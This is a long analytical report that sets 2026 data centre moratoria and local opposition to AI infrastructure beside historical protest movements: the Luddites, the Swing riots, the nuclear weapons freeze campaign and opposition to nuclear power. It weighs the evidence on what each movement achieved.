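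New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data centre permits in June (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). In July Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order imposing the first statewide moratorium, a one-year pause on state permits for data centres drawing 50 megawatts or more. By December the legislature was sending her a bill with stricter rules, which many upstate residents wanted her to sign, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

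In August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered a pause on connecting data centres to the electricity grid and an audit of projects. Heatmap counts this as a moratorium, but a pause on grid connections does not itself forbid construction, and a data centre with its own gas turbines may not need the grid. One of the largest projects to start in October was still in Texas, at Abilene, where the developer Crusoe began building 450 megawatts of data centre capacity for Microsoft, according to *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*, an analysis of satellite images by the data company Cleanview. Crusoe may already have arranged its power supply.

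Other states may follow. In New Mexico, colleagues told Representative Micaela Lara Cadena in July that her proposed moratorium was "dead on arrival". Two months later Deb Haaland, who has since been elected governor, adopted the idea, and she has pledged to order a pause on her first day in office. Lara Cadena now fears that politicians who helped bring a huge data centre to the state are "co-opting" the moratorium to weaken the rules that follow it, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). In Washington State, Governor Bob Ferguson has backed tighter regulation, while environmental justice groups want a moratorium, according to Sundberg's *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (2026).

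In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose a national moratorium on AI data centres, but it has not become law. In July, a House committee voted 52–0 for a separate bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. If that bill passes, residents will have less reason to fear higher electricity bills, and developers may find it easier to build.

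### Neighbours and pause campaigners

Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) reported that nearly 200 activists, both Republicans and Democrats, gathered in Virginia to share their concerns. On one weekend in July 2026, opponents held 142 protests in 42 states. Data Center Watch counts 843 opposition groups, far more than PauseAI US has.

Some people in the industry doubt that the movement is spontaneous. A developer in Utah claimed that opponents came in by bus, and some energy commentators say that national environmental funders pay for local groups. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that data centres meet the same resistance as solar farms and blocks of flats. If he is right, the protests reveal little about what Americans think of AI. Polls partly support him. In a Gallup survey, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their neighbourhood,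 and opponents worried mainly about water and power.

In August 2026 a poll for Heatmap found that 75% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, while a year earlier they had been roughly evenly split, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Ordinary dislike of construction cannot easily explain such a sudden change. The general backlash against AI may account for part of it, and so may news about electricity prices.

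*Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) notes that dislike of AI itself motivates some local activists but is almost entirely absent from state bills. The bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is an exception. Its moratorium would end only after Congress had passed comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labour protections, so it uses a popular local grievance to advance something close to what pause campaigners want.

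AI campaigners have mostly tried to bring data-centre opponents to their own marches, as Stop the AI Race did in San Francisco. In October 2026 people protested against both AI and data centres outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing. There seems to be no public account of PauseAI or Stop AI leading a fight over a particular site. Either group would bring volunteers, but a warning about extinction could hurt the residents' case. Zoning law concerns the use of land, so a council that refused a permit over fears of superintelligence would make it easier for the developer to sue.

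The two groups also want different outcomes. Homeowners succeed if the data centre goes to the next county, or if the developer buries the power lines and pays for the water, but neither outcome would slow AI development.

### Do local wins slow AI?

Counts of cancelled projects can overstate how much local campaigns reduce data centre construction. A company that needs ten data centres might apply in 15 towns because it expects some refusals. If five towns refuse, the company can still build all ten, but a tracker would record five cancellations. Companies also announce far more data centres than they build, as Cleanview points out, so opponents sometimes defeat a project that would have failed anyway.

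Cleanview's satellite images are better evidence because they show what developers actually started. From July to September 2026, developers in the United States started building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity, 55% more than a year earlier but 28% less than in the previous three months. The number of buildings fell from 96 to 65 over the same three months. The protests could have contributed to the summer fall, but the timing of a few large projects also affected its size. In October developers started another 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly figure on record, and about a third of that came from three very large projects. If those three had started a few weeks sooner, the summer fall in capacity would have been 14% instead of 28%.

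Shortages could also explain a slowdown. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cited an estimate that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 might arrive late, and listed power supply, permits and opposition as causes. The Week's *Data centers* added shortages of workers and gas turbines. The causes overlap, because a company that cannot get power at one site depends more on getting permission at its other sites.

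There is only limited evidence for the argument that construction moves elsewhere. A consultant who helps companies choose sites said that local restrictions "do limit where we are looking", which implies that her clients look elsewhere. Companies worldwide leased a record 18 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026), and Austin, Dallas and West Texas were among the five busiest markets. Those leases show that demand continued despite the protests, but researchers would have to track individual developers from town to town to show that projects moved.

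So far the local campaigns have probably made construction slower and more expensive without reducing it much. Heatmap puts cancellations at $260 billion, while Cleanview estimates that developers started projects worth about $1 trillion in 2026. Statewide pauses could have more effect because they leave developers fewer places to build. Nine states, with 41% of the country's planned capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised one. Most of these pledges would exempt projects already under construction, which total 58 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the data centres now operating in the United States.

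## The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s mostly had no vote, and the law forbade them to form a union, whereas residents who lose a fight over a data centre today can vote out the council that approved it. The workers signed threatening letters with the name of Ned Ludd, a legendary apprentice who took an order to "square his needles" literally and flattened his knitting frame with a hammer. People now use "Luddite" for anyone who fears new technology without understanding it.

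Historians have for decades rejected the idea that Luddism was a pointless frenzy. Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952) disputed it, and E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) treated Luddism as a step towards trade unions and class consciousness. Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* (2004) describes skilled artisans defending their wages, their jobs and the reputation of their trades. Binfield thinks they had bigger problems than machines, since war with Napoleon had closed foreign markets and bad harvests had raised food prices. But machines were something they could attack directly.

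### Three trades

The attacks began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-powered machines. Most rented their frames and owed the rent whether or not they had work. They attacked the "wide frame", which, as Randall (2006) points out in *Engines of Mischief*, knitters had long used without dispute for pantaloons and other goods. But some hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, had started using it to make flat cloth, which workers cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. Women and apprentices could make these "cut-ups" with little training. The knitters thought such shoddy goods would ruin the whole trade, and they believed that a charter from Charles II allowed them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods.

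The Luddites often chose their targets carefully. In November 1811 a band attacked a hosier's house in Bulwell and lost a man to gunfire. The others forced their way in and smashed every wide frame, but spared the standard ones. Other raiders broke frames whose owners paid reduced rates, and some that women worked. The knitters were protecting men who had served an apprenticeship from competitors who had not, as well as protecting customers from bad stockings.

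The machine itself threatened the croppers of Yorkshire. They finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with hand shears that weighed 40 or 50 pounds, and a shearing frame could do the same job with a much less skilled operator. At James Brook's workshop near Huddersfield, Luddites smashed a shearing frame that he had already taken apart for fear of them, but left all his hand shears undamaged.

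In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers attacked steam-powered looms, which had only just become profitable for coarse cloth. The looms stood in factories, so an attack needed a crowd, and the crowds often came from riots over food. Some threats were still selective. A letter signed "General Justice" threatened to burn the factory of Thomas Garside of Stockport, but gave him seven days to remove his machines first because a fire would also hurt the other masters who worked there. On 24 April 1812 rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

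### Collective bargaining by riot

Parliament had banned trade unions and collective bargaining in 1799, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*. Workers could still bargain by damaging property, as they had for more than a century. Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot".

Frame-breaking suited a trade whose workers were scattered across dozens of villages, where strikes were hard to organise and people without savings or a strike fund were always tempted to go back to work. Nobody could work a broken frame, so breaking it enforced the strike. It also cost the hosier money, since he usually owned the frame, and he could not guard every cottage. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham reported that the knitters were striking against a firm whose workers mostly owned their frames, but that breaking frames was perhaps the best way to coerce the firms that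 rented them out.

The events of 1811 fit this account well. Early that year, knitters broke into workshops in the village of Arnold and removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without damaging them permanently. The hosiers would not compromise. On 11 March, knitters demonstrated in Nottingham, left quietly when the magistrates called out troops, and broke about 50 frames at Arnold later that day. Two weeks later, a meeting of hosiers condemned the violence and recommended that the whole trade return to the old prices for properly made stockings.

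Demand for stockings was falling, so the hosiers had no obvious commercial reason to raise what they paid, and the attacks probably influenced their decision. The agreement lasted through the summer, then broke down as trade got worse. After new attacks in November, some hosiers raised their rates again, and the knitters published a list of the firms that had signed, implying that Ludd would leave them alone. But many hosiers ignored the agreement, and the frame-breaking resumed in December.

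Hobsbawm distinguished machine-breaking as a bargaining tactic from real hostility to labour-saving machines, which he thought was weaker and less common than people assume. The bargaining theory fits the croppers less well. They wanted the shearing frames gone, because a better wage would not have helped a man whose employer no longer needed him.

### Petitions

Workers also asked Parliament for help, before and during the attacks. The knitters petitioned in 1778 for regulation of their trade and rioted after Parliament refused, which fits Lubrano's view that people whose worries are ignored may turn violent. The croppers relied on an old law against the gig mill, a machine that raised the surface of the cloth before shearing. Large manufacturers campaigned against such laws, and Parliament repealed them in 1809.

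In 1812 the knitters formed a committee, collected signatures around the county and lobbied in London for a bill to regulate their trade. For a while they had some hope of success. That July the House of Lords rejected the bill, and Lord Sidmouth, the new Home Secretary, said he hoped nobody would propose such a principle again.

Randall thinks continued disorder helped the hosiers defeat the bill. In April two men had shot and wounded a hosier, William Trentham, who was said to have cut the wages of two women and told them to complain to Ned Ludd. This may be an early case of a negative radical flank effect. But Sidmouth objected to the principle of regulating the trade, so the Lords would probably have rejected the bill even if the county had been quiet.

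### Soldiers and hangings

The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites. Hobsbawm noted that this was far more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808, though most of the men at home were part-time soldiers or militia.

An Act of 1788 already punished frame-breaking with up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. In March 1812 Parliament made the offence punishable by death, over the objections of Lord Byron and a few other peers. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that his informers would stop talking if their evidence might get a man hanged. The five men whom a Nottinghamshire court convicted that month had acted before the new law, so the judge could only order transportation, for seven or 14 years.

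In Yorkshire the Luddites had begun to attack people. By early April 1812 most of the small workshops had lost their shearing frames, which left only the large, well-defended mills. William Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds and kept soldiers there at night. When a large band attacked it that month, he and the soldiers drove them off and fatally wounded two. Later in April a group led by George Mellor shot and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, as he was going home from market.

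A special court at York tried the Yorkshire Luddites in January 1813. Prosecutors charged more than 60 men, and about half went free. Seventeen were hanged, including Mellor and two others for Horsfall's murder. The new Act covered only the knitting trade, so prosecutors relied on older capital crimes such as murder, robbery and attacking a mill.

### What the Luddites won, and why they stopped

The knitters got the old prices for their work back for one summer and won some further increases that winter. Hosiers negotiated with them in public and paid them more, so in William Gamson's terms they briefly gained both acceptance and new advantages. In Yorkshire the small masters took down their shearing frames and did not try to put them back that spring. After two attacks on its mill at Middleton, near Manchester, Daniel Burton's firm announced that it would stop using its power looms, reportedly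 because its insurers would not cover the losses.

The shearmen of Wiltshire, who did the same work as the croppers, had waged a longer campaign earlier. In 1802 they burned barns and attacked mills. Petitioners wrote in 1816 that Trowbridge had had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war, but that their number was now growing daily. The attacks may have delayed the machines by more than ten years. Hobsbawm cautioned that many employers did not want the machines either, and that nobody can separate their reluctance from their fear of the workers.

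Binfield gives several reasons for the end of Luddism. The government lifted its trade restrictions in 1812, food became somewhat cheaper, employers made some concessions, and soldiers and spies made raids more dangerous. These changes came too close together to tell how much each one mattered. The York hangings cannot have ended the Yorkshire movement, which had already died down by then, but they may have discouraged people from reviving it. Frame-breaking returned to the Midlands in 1814 and to Leicestershire in 1816.

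### The Swing riots and their effects

Economists have measured the causes and effects of a later wave of machine-breaking. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began to riot, and by 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest across England and Wales. The rioters signed their threats "Captain Swing". One of their main targets was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Labourers had earned up to half of their winter income from threshing by hand.

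*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots of 1830 to 1832. Caprettini and Voth searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for the machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others. This difference could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their labourers' mood. These parishes also had fewer riots, although they had been no calmer before 1830.

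By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That is surprisingly many, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots, and gaps in the records probably explain much of it. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, each recorded machine would represent about nine real ones, and each real machine would have led to about 0.7 extra riots. The method also assumes that soil affected unrest only through the machines, which is hard to verify.

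The simple association between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns. Caprettini and Voth suggest that labourers there could leave for other work instead of rioting.

The labourers soon lost the wage increases they had won, but according to Hobsbawm the threshing machines never returned on anything like the old scale. Some farmers had left their machines out for the rioters to break. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that new technology spread more slowly for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article omits this finding, so the finding is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

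The riots may also have helped to change the constitution. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, studied the election of 1831, which was in effect a referendum on a bill to extend the vote. They counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared the results with earlier elections. Each additional riot raised reformers' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. The riots were not correlated with the results of the 1830 election, which came before almost all of them, so they probably did not simply happen in places that already favoured reform.

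Supporters of reform won 42.9% of English seats in 1830 and 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots alone would have raised their share to 48.1%. They describe this as about half of the increase, though it is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give larger effects. Even the smaller estimate matters, because the Commons had passed an earlier version of the bill by a single vote.

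Aidt and Franck think that voters who saw the violence supported a limited reform for fear of a revolution. The election results don't show why people voted as they did, and some voters may have sympathised with the labourers. The riots still seem to have had a large indirect effect on people the rioters were not trying to persuade. The labourers wanted work and better wages, and most probably had no plan to change the electoral system. The Reform Act of 1832 gave them no vote. The courts sentenced 252 people to death for their part in the riots, although most escaped execution. The effect also depended on a party that already wanted reform and an election within months of the riots.

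### The word "Luddite" in the argument over AI

Defenders of AI use "Luddite" as an insult. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to people who had warned that AI could destroy humanity, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Some critics of the industry proudly call themselves Luddites. The journalist Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) presents the Luddites as an example for workers facing automation today. Binfield had already objected to both uses because he thinks the word makes sense only in its historical setting.

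The comparison with the Luddites is weak for most pause campaigners, because PauseAI's software developers mostly fear a disaster that may never come, while a cropper in 1812 could see the machine that was about to replace him. The illustrators who joined the London march are much closer to the knitters, since both groups complained that cheap imitations were driving down their pay and the quality of the work. But workers like them can now organise legally. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios may use AI.

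A knitter who broke a frame could say that he had no union and no vote, and that Parliament had ignored his trade's petitions. Americans campaigning to pause or ban AI can vote, lobby and march, so they have a much weaker excuse for breaking the law. British campaigners can do the same at home, but they have no vote in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

The croppers shared a problem with AI campaigners. They could frighten a small workshop into giving up its shearing frame, but the workshop then had to compete with mills like Cartwright's, which could finish cloth more cheaply. The croppers needed a rule for the whole trade, and Parliament had just repealed the closest thing they had to one. An AI company that paused alone would also be at a disadvantage against its competitors, which is why PauseAI wants a treaty that binds every developer.

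## The nuclear weapons freeze campaign, 1980 to 1987

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, urged a meeting of peace groups to demand that the United States and the Soviet Union stop their arms race together. The groups were already campaigning for the United States to stop alone. Forsberg told them that if they called on both countries to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, credits this speech with starting the movement.

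Forsberg's institute and three religious and pacifist groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Each side would keep the weapons it had, and reductions would come later. Forsberg and a colleague also drew up a four-year plan for the campaign to win over peace organisations first, then large interest groups and the general public, and only then enter electoral politics.

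### Why both sides had to stop

The sociologist David Meyer says in *How to Save the World* that governments had usually defeated peace campaigns by replacing the fear of nuclear war with the fear of a nuclear-armed enemy. A mutual freeze addressed the second fear because it would limit American weapons only once the same limit applied to Soviet ones. The condition also meant that the American government could not grant the demand by itself, and that voters who supported the freeze had to leave the details to negotiators. Stop the AI Race wants AI laboratories to agree to a similarly conditional pause.

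The freeze was fair only if the two arsenals were roughly equal. Forsberg said they were. Reagan thought the Soviet Union was ahead, in which case a freeze would have made its lead permanent. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the freeze "a false answer" to real problems. Supporters and opponents could count the same weapons and still disagree about which country was ahead, because the Soviet Union had more large land-based missiles and the United States had more warheads on submarines.

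Each country also had to be able to catch the other cheating. The Texas Observer (1982) reported that satellites, radar and seismic sensors could verify much of a freeze, but that experts disagreed about whether warhead production could be verified, since workers can assemble warheads indoors. A halt to making plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the explosive materials, would have required inspectors at some nuclear plants. A contributor to a discussion published by the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that even then, both countries could make more bombs from their stockpiles of many tens of tons. At about five kilograms of plutonium per warhead, ten tonnes would be enough for 2,000.

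In September 1982 the Federation of American Scientists (1982) suggested that imperfect verification might still deter cheating, because Soviet planners did not know everything American intelligence could detect. A freeze is also simpler to police than a limit in one respect, because a single test flight of a new missile is a violation, whereas inspectors enforcing a limit have to count missiles.

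### From town meetings to Congress

The freeze first went to a vote in November 1980, sooner than the campaign's leaders wanted. Supporters in western Massachusetts put it on the ballot, and it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted, on the same day Reagan won the presidency. At its first national conference, in March 1981, the campaign chose Randy Kehler, a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, as coordinator. The organisers turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and opened their headquarters in St. Louis, because they wanted the campaign to look like a movement of ordinary Americans.

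Reagan's new administration helped the freeze campaign by planning a large nuclear build-up and talking about prevailing in a nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) gave the administration "ironic" credit for the revolt against the arms race. Meyer thinks movements against nuclear weapons usually grow this way. Small groups campaign all the time with little effect, until a change of policy shuts out some experts and politicians, who then turn to the public for help. Under Reagan, arms controllers lost their influence and joined pacifists, who had never had any, in campaigning for a freeze.

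In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered a freeze voted for it. On 12 June, protesters marched in New York and rallied in Central Park. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million and calls it the largest political rally in American history up to then, while Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, says one million. Both are sympathetic to the movement, and neither explains how the crowd was counted. Even half that number would be more than a thousand times the size of any AI protest so far.

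That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together had about a third of the country's voters. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the local votes. Wisconsin voted first, in September, and approved the freeze by 641,514 votes to 205,018 (Ballotpedia, *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*). In Oregon the freeze was the only statewide measure to pass (Matassa, 1982, *Oregon awaits the freeze*).

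| State | In favour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 75.8% | Ballotpedia |
| New Jersey | 66.0% | Ballotpedia |
| Oregon | 61.5% | Matassa |
| Rhode Island | 58.7% | Ballotpedia |
| California | 52.3% | Ballotpedia |
| Arizona | 45.1% | Ballotpedia |

About 18 million people across the country voted on the freeze, and roughly 60% supported it. The measures had no legal force over nuclear policy. Oregon's required the governor to write to the president, and California's required a similar letter to Congress and the secretaries of state and defence. Voters therefore risked nothing by supporting the freeze, which probably helped it to win, but no earlier campaign had put a single question to so many Americans.

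Polls showed even more support for the freeze. Five surveys in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a chapter from a history textbook, cites a 1982 poll in which 57% wanted an immediate freeze, so the level of support may have depended on how the question was worded. By November 1983 more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the freeze. The Roman Catholic Church, most large Protestant denominations, the American Nurses Association and 25 national trade unions had also endorsed it.

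Congress was more hesitant. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a resolution for an immediate negotiated freeze with one for a freeze that would begin only after both countries had made deep cuts. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that Reagan had endorsed a similar proposal. Democrats gained seats that November, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

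During the House debates, supporters had trouble saying exactly what a freeze would stop. According to Warrior Maven's *China's Nuclear Weapons Explosion*, a hostile account, they had to adjourn and write a 50-page paper explaining why the air force could replace a B-52 bomber's engines but not its wings. The resolution did not oblige Reagan to negotiate, and the Republican Senate rejected a similar one. Later in May the House also voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have halted. Many members evidently thought they could satisfy the campaign without giving up the weapons.

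### How the government answered

The White House took the campaign seriously. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that he had chaired a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies to oppose it. The group sent speakers around the country. Reagan said in California that a freeze would leave the country open to "nuclear blackmail".

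Reagan also accused the campaign of serving Moscow. In November 1982 he told a press conference that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate it, and cited two articles in *Reader's Digest* and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the movement, and the FBI said the same in a report released in March 1983. Soviet leaders favoured a freeze, but that does not show they controlled the American campaign.

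Meanwhile, the administration had begun to sound more like its critics. In April 1982, a month after Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and told protesters, "I'm with you." In May he proposed talks to cut each side's ballistic missile warheads by at least a third. He could now argue that a freeze was too modest, because it would leave every existing missile in place.

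In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield that would shoot down incoming missiles. Many scientists doubted that it could work, but it let Reagan promise safety from nuclear war without an agreement with Moscow. It also put the campaigners in the awkward position of opposing something he described as purely defensive.

Some conservatives thought Reagan had conceded too much. *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, by Wittner, quotes the activist Terry Dolan's complaint that "the 'peace' movement has co-opted the administration". But the administration had changed its language and opened talks while still building every weapon it had planned, so in William Gamson's sense of the word, it had so far co-opted the movement.

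### Why the movement shrank

Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, whose party had put the freeze in its platform. Most voters still told pollsters they liked the idea. But Reagan said during the campaign that he wanted to reduce nuclear weapons, so freeze supporters could vote for him without feeling inconsistent, and many cared more about the economy.

Meyer argues that protest declines when governments appear able to manage the danger, whether or not they have removed it. He rejects the common explanation that members get tired. Once American and Soviet diplomats were negotiating, supporters had less reason to spend their weekends collecting signatures. The freeze slogan also became less useful, because members of a large coalition who all oppose the arms race may disagree about whether to accept a particular treaty.

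The coalition then broke up, following a pattern that Meyer (2003) describes in *Social Movements and Public Policy*. Churches, service clubs and professional bodies took up the issue of nuclear weapons when the public was paying attention. When attention fades, such groups tend to return to their usual work, while the committed groups compete for the remaining money and members. Press coverage of the freeze fell sharply after 1983. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older peace organisation, and the combined group is now called Peace Action.

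Meyer explains why the campaign faded while American military spending was still rising and NATO was putting new missiles into Europe. The Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in November 1983, when those missiles began to arrive, so for over a year there was little progress to reassure the public. Reagan's change of tone and his promise of a missile shield may have mattered more than diplomacy in that period.

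### Did protest bring about the INF Treaty?

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It abolished the missiles that huge crowds had protested against in Western Europe: the Soviet SS-20s, and the Pershing II and cruise missiles that NATO had deployed in response. Historians still disagree about how much the protesters contributed to the treaty.

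The best evidence that the protesters influenced American policy concerns the "zero option", which Reagan proposed in November 1981 after large European marches. Under it, NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The History News Network reports that on the evening of the proposal Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor, "We got the idea of the 'zero option' from your banners." He was joking, at least in part, and the administration hoped the offer would weaken the protests. But it remained the American position, and the treaty six years later followed the same principle. The influence came mainly from the European movement, since the freeze campaign was still small in 1981.

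The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who had joined the freeze protests as a student, has tried to measure the American campaign's influence separately. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) concludes that Reagan's government had meant to put off talks until it had modernised its weapons, and that pressure from the freeze made it negotiate sooner. Once serious talks began, protesters had little influence over the terms. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) had also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks across the Cold War, after allowing statistically for other influences. There were few such decisions to analyse, so this finding depends heavily on the case studies.

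Wittner makes the larger claim that the movement changed the minds of both leaders, and he relies on what they and their advisers said. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, recalled in his memoirs that Reagan told him in the autumn of 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to Moscow and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Shultz is a good witness because he was horrified by the idea and had no reason to flatter the protesters. But Reagan may have disliked nuclear weapons long before the freeze campaign, and Knopf thinks the movement helped to bring out a feeling he already had.

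A war scare may also have made Reagan more eager to talk in 1984. *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?* (Knopf, 2004) describes how Soviet intelligence came to fear in the autumn of 1983 that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack, and how Western governments took steps to reassure Moscow when they found out. But the scare came too late to explain why Reagan changed his language in April 1982 or proposed cuts that May. The timing of those steps fits pressure from the freeze campaign much better.

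The timing suggests that the treaty itself owed more to Gorbachev than to the freeze campaign. The campaign was at its strongest in 1982 and 1983, when the talks produced nothing. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, when the campaign was already fading, and signed the treaty within three years. In February 1987 he also dropped his demand that a deal on these missiles wait for limits on Reagan's missile shield. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) describes Reagan as Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable" partner, and gives more weight to Reagan's willingness to talk than to his military build-up.

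Protesters may have influenced Gorbachev too. He often met Western campaigners, and in 1988 he said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists and antiwar organisations. But he also wanted their goodwill, so his public thanks are weaker evidence than private records would be. Evangelista, who studied the Soviet side, argues in *Unarmed Forces* that networks of scientists and doctors across the two blocs helped arms control. Stephanie Freeman, a historian at the State Department, used newly declassified documents to argue that protesters and the two leaders together reshaped arms control, according to the Wilson Center's *Dreams for a Decade*. Neither scholar gives the freeze campaign sole credit, and the scientists Evangelista describes mostly worked through private contacts rather than marches.

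Other historians think Soviet leaders had to end the arms race, with or without the protests, because their economy was so weak. Economic trouble gave Gorbachev a good reason to want cuts, but it does not explain why his predecessors, who had much the same economy, walked out of the talks.

Admirers of Reagan credit his military build-up, which they say forced the Soviet Union into a race it could not afford. Knopf objects that Soviet military spending never rose to match Reagan's, so the build-up cannot have ruined the Soviet economy in that way. He thinks it worked indirectly, by discrediting the Soviet belief that history was moving in socialism's favour, which made room for new ideas. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* asks those who believe in the build-up for supporting evidence from Soviet sources.

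Their argument about the INF Treaty is stronger. If both sides had frozen deployment in 1982, the Soviet Union would have kept its SS-20s and NATO would have had no missiles to trade for them. The campaigners expected reductions to follow a freeze, but Soviet leaders would have had less to gain from giving up the SS-20s. The protests quite possibly helped bring about a treaty that a freeze would have made harder to get.

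Protesters in Europe and America probably made Reagan offer terms and start talks earlier than he had planned, and Gorbachev then accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Without Gorbachev, the protests might have produced years of talks and no treaty. Reagan might still have come round to negotiating in his second term if there had been no protests, but nobody can say how much would have been lost through the delay.

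### What the treaty covered

The INF Treaty went further than a freeze for one class of weapon but did not limit any others. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction and kept a permanent post at the gates of a missile factory in each country. Sceptics of the freeze had doubted that Moscow would ever allow such access.

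Both countries could still test nuclear explosives underground and build long-range missiles, bombers and submarines. They could also keep the warheads from the missiles they destroyed. Wittner also credits the movement with the larger cuts and the halt to testing in the early 1990s, but the Soviet Union was collapsing by then, so it is much harder to establish how much the campaign contributed.

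The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the charge and had already suspended its own participation. In *Froze and reversed the arms race* (2026), a post on his blog Politics Outdoors, Meyer warns that a movement's victories are "not necessarily permanent". For the anniversary of the New York rally, the Arms Control Association (2025) published an appeal again calling for a "mutual and verifiable halt", this time by all the nuclear-armed states.

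## Protest against nuclear power in four countries

The freeze campaign needed two hostile governments to agree. Opponents of nuclear power stations in the same years had easier targets, because a reactor needs a site, a licence and large loans, much as a data centre does today. After the oil crisis of 1973, governments in Western Europe and North America planned many new reactors. People who feared accidents and radioactive waste, or who farmed nearby, fought the plans with similar tactics in each country, but the results differed widely. By 1986 France had carried out almost all of its programme, while the United States had given up 40% of its planned reactors, according to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*.

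### Kitschelt's two questions

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared protests against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He thought differences between the countries' political systems explained what the protesters did and achieved. He asked how open each system was to new demands and how well the state could carry out its decisions.

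Kitschelt's *Institucionalni pogoji za inovacije na področju energetske politike*, a Slovene translation of part of his 1983 book, explains both ideas. A system is open if newcomers can get parties, parliaments or officials to take up their demands. Someone must then combine those demands into a coalition that can win a decision. A parliament split among many small parties may hear everyone and still decide nothing, so a system that lets in too many demands may not be open in practice.

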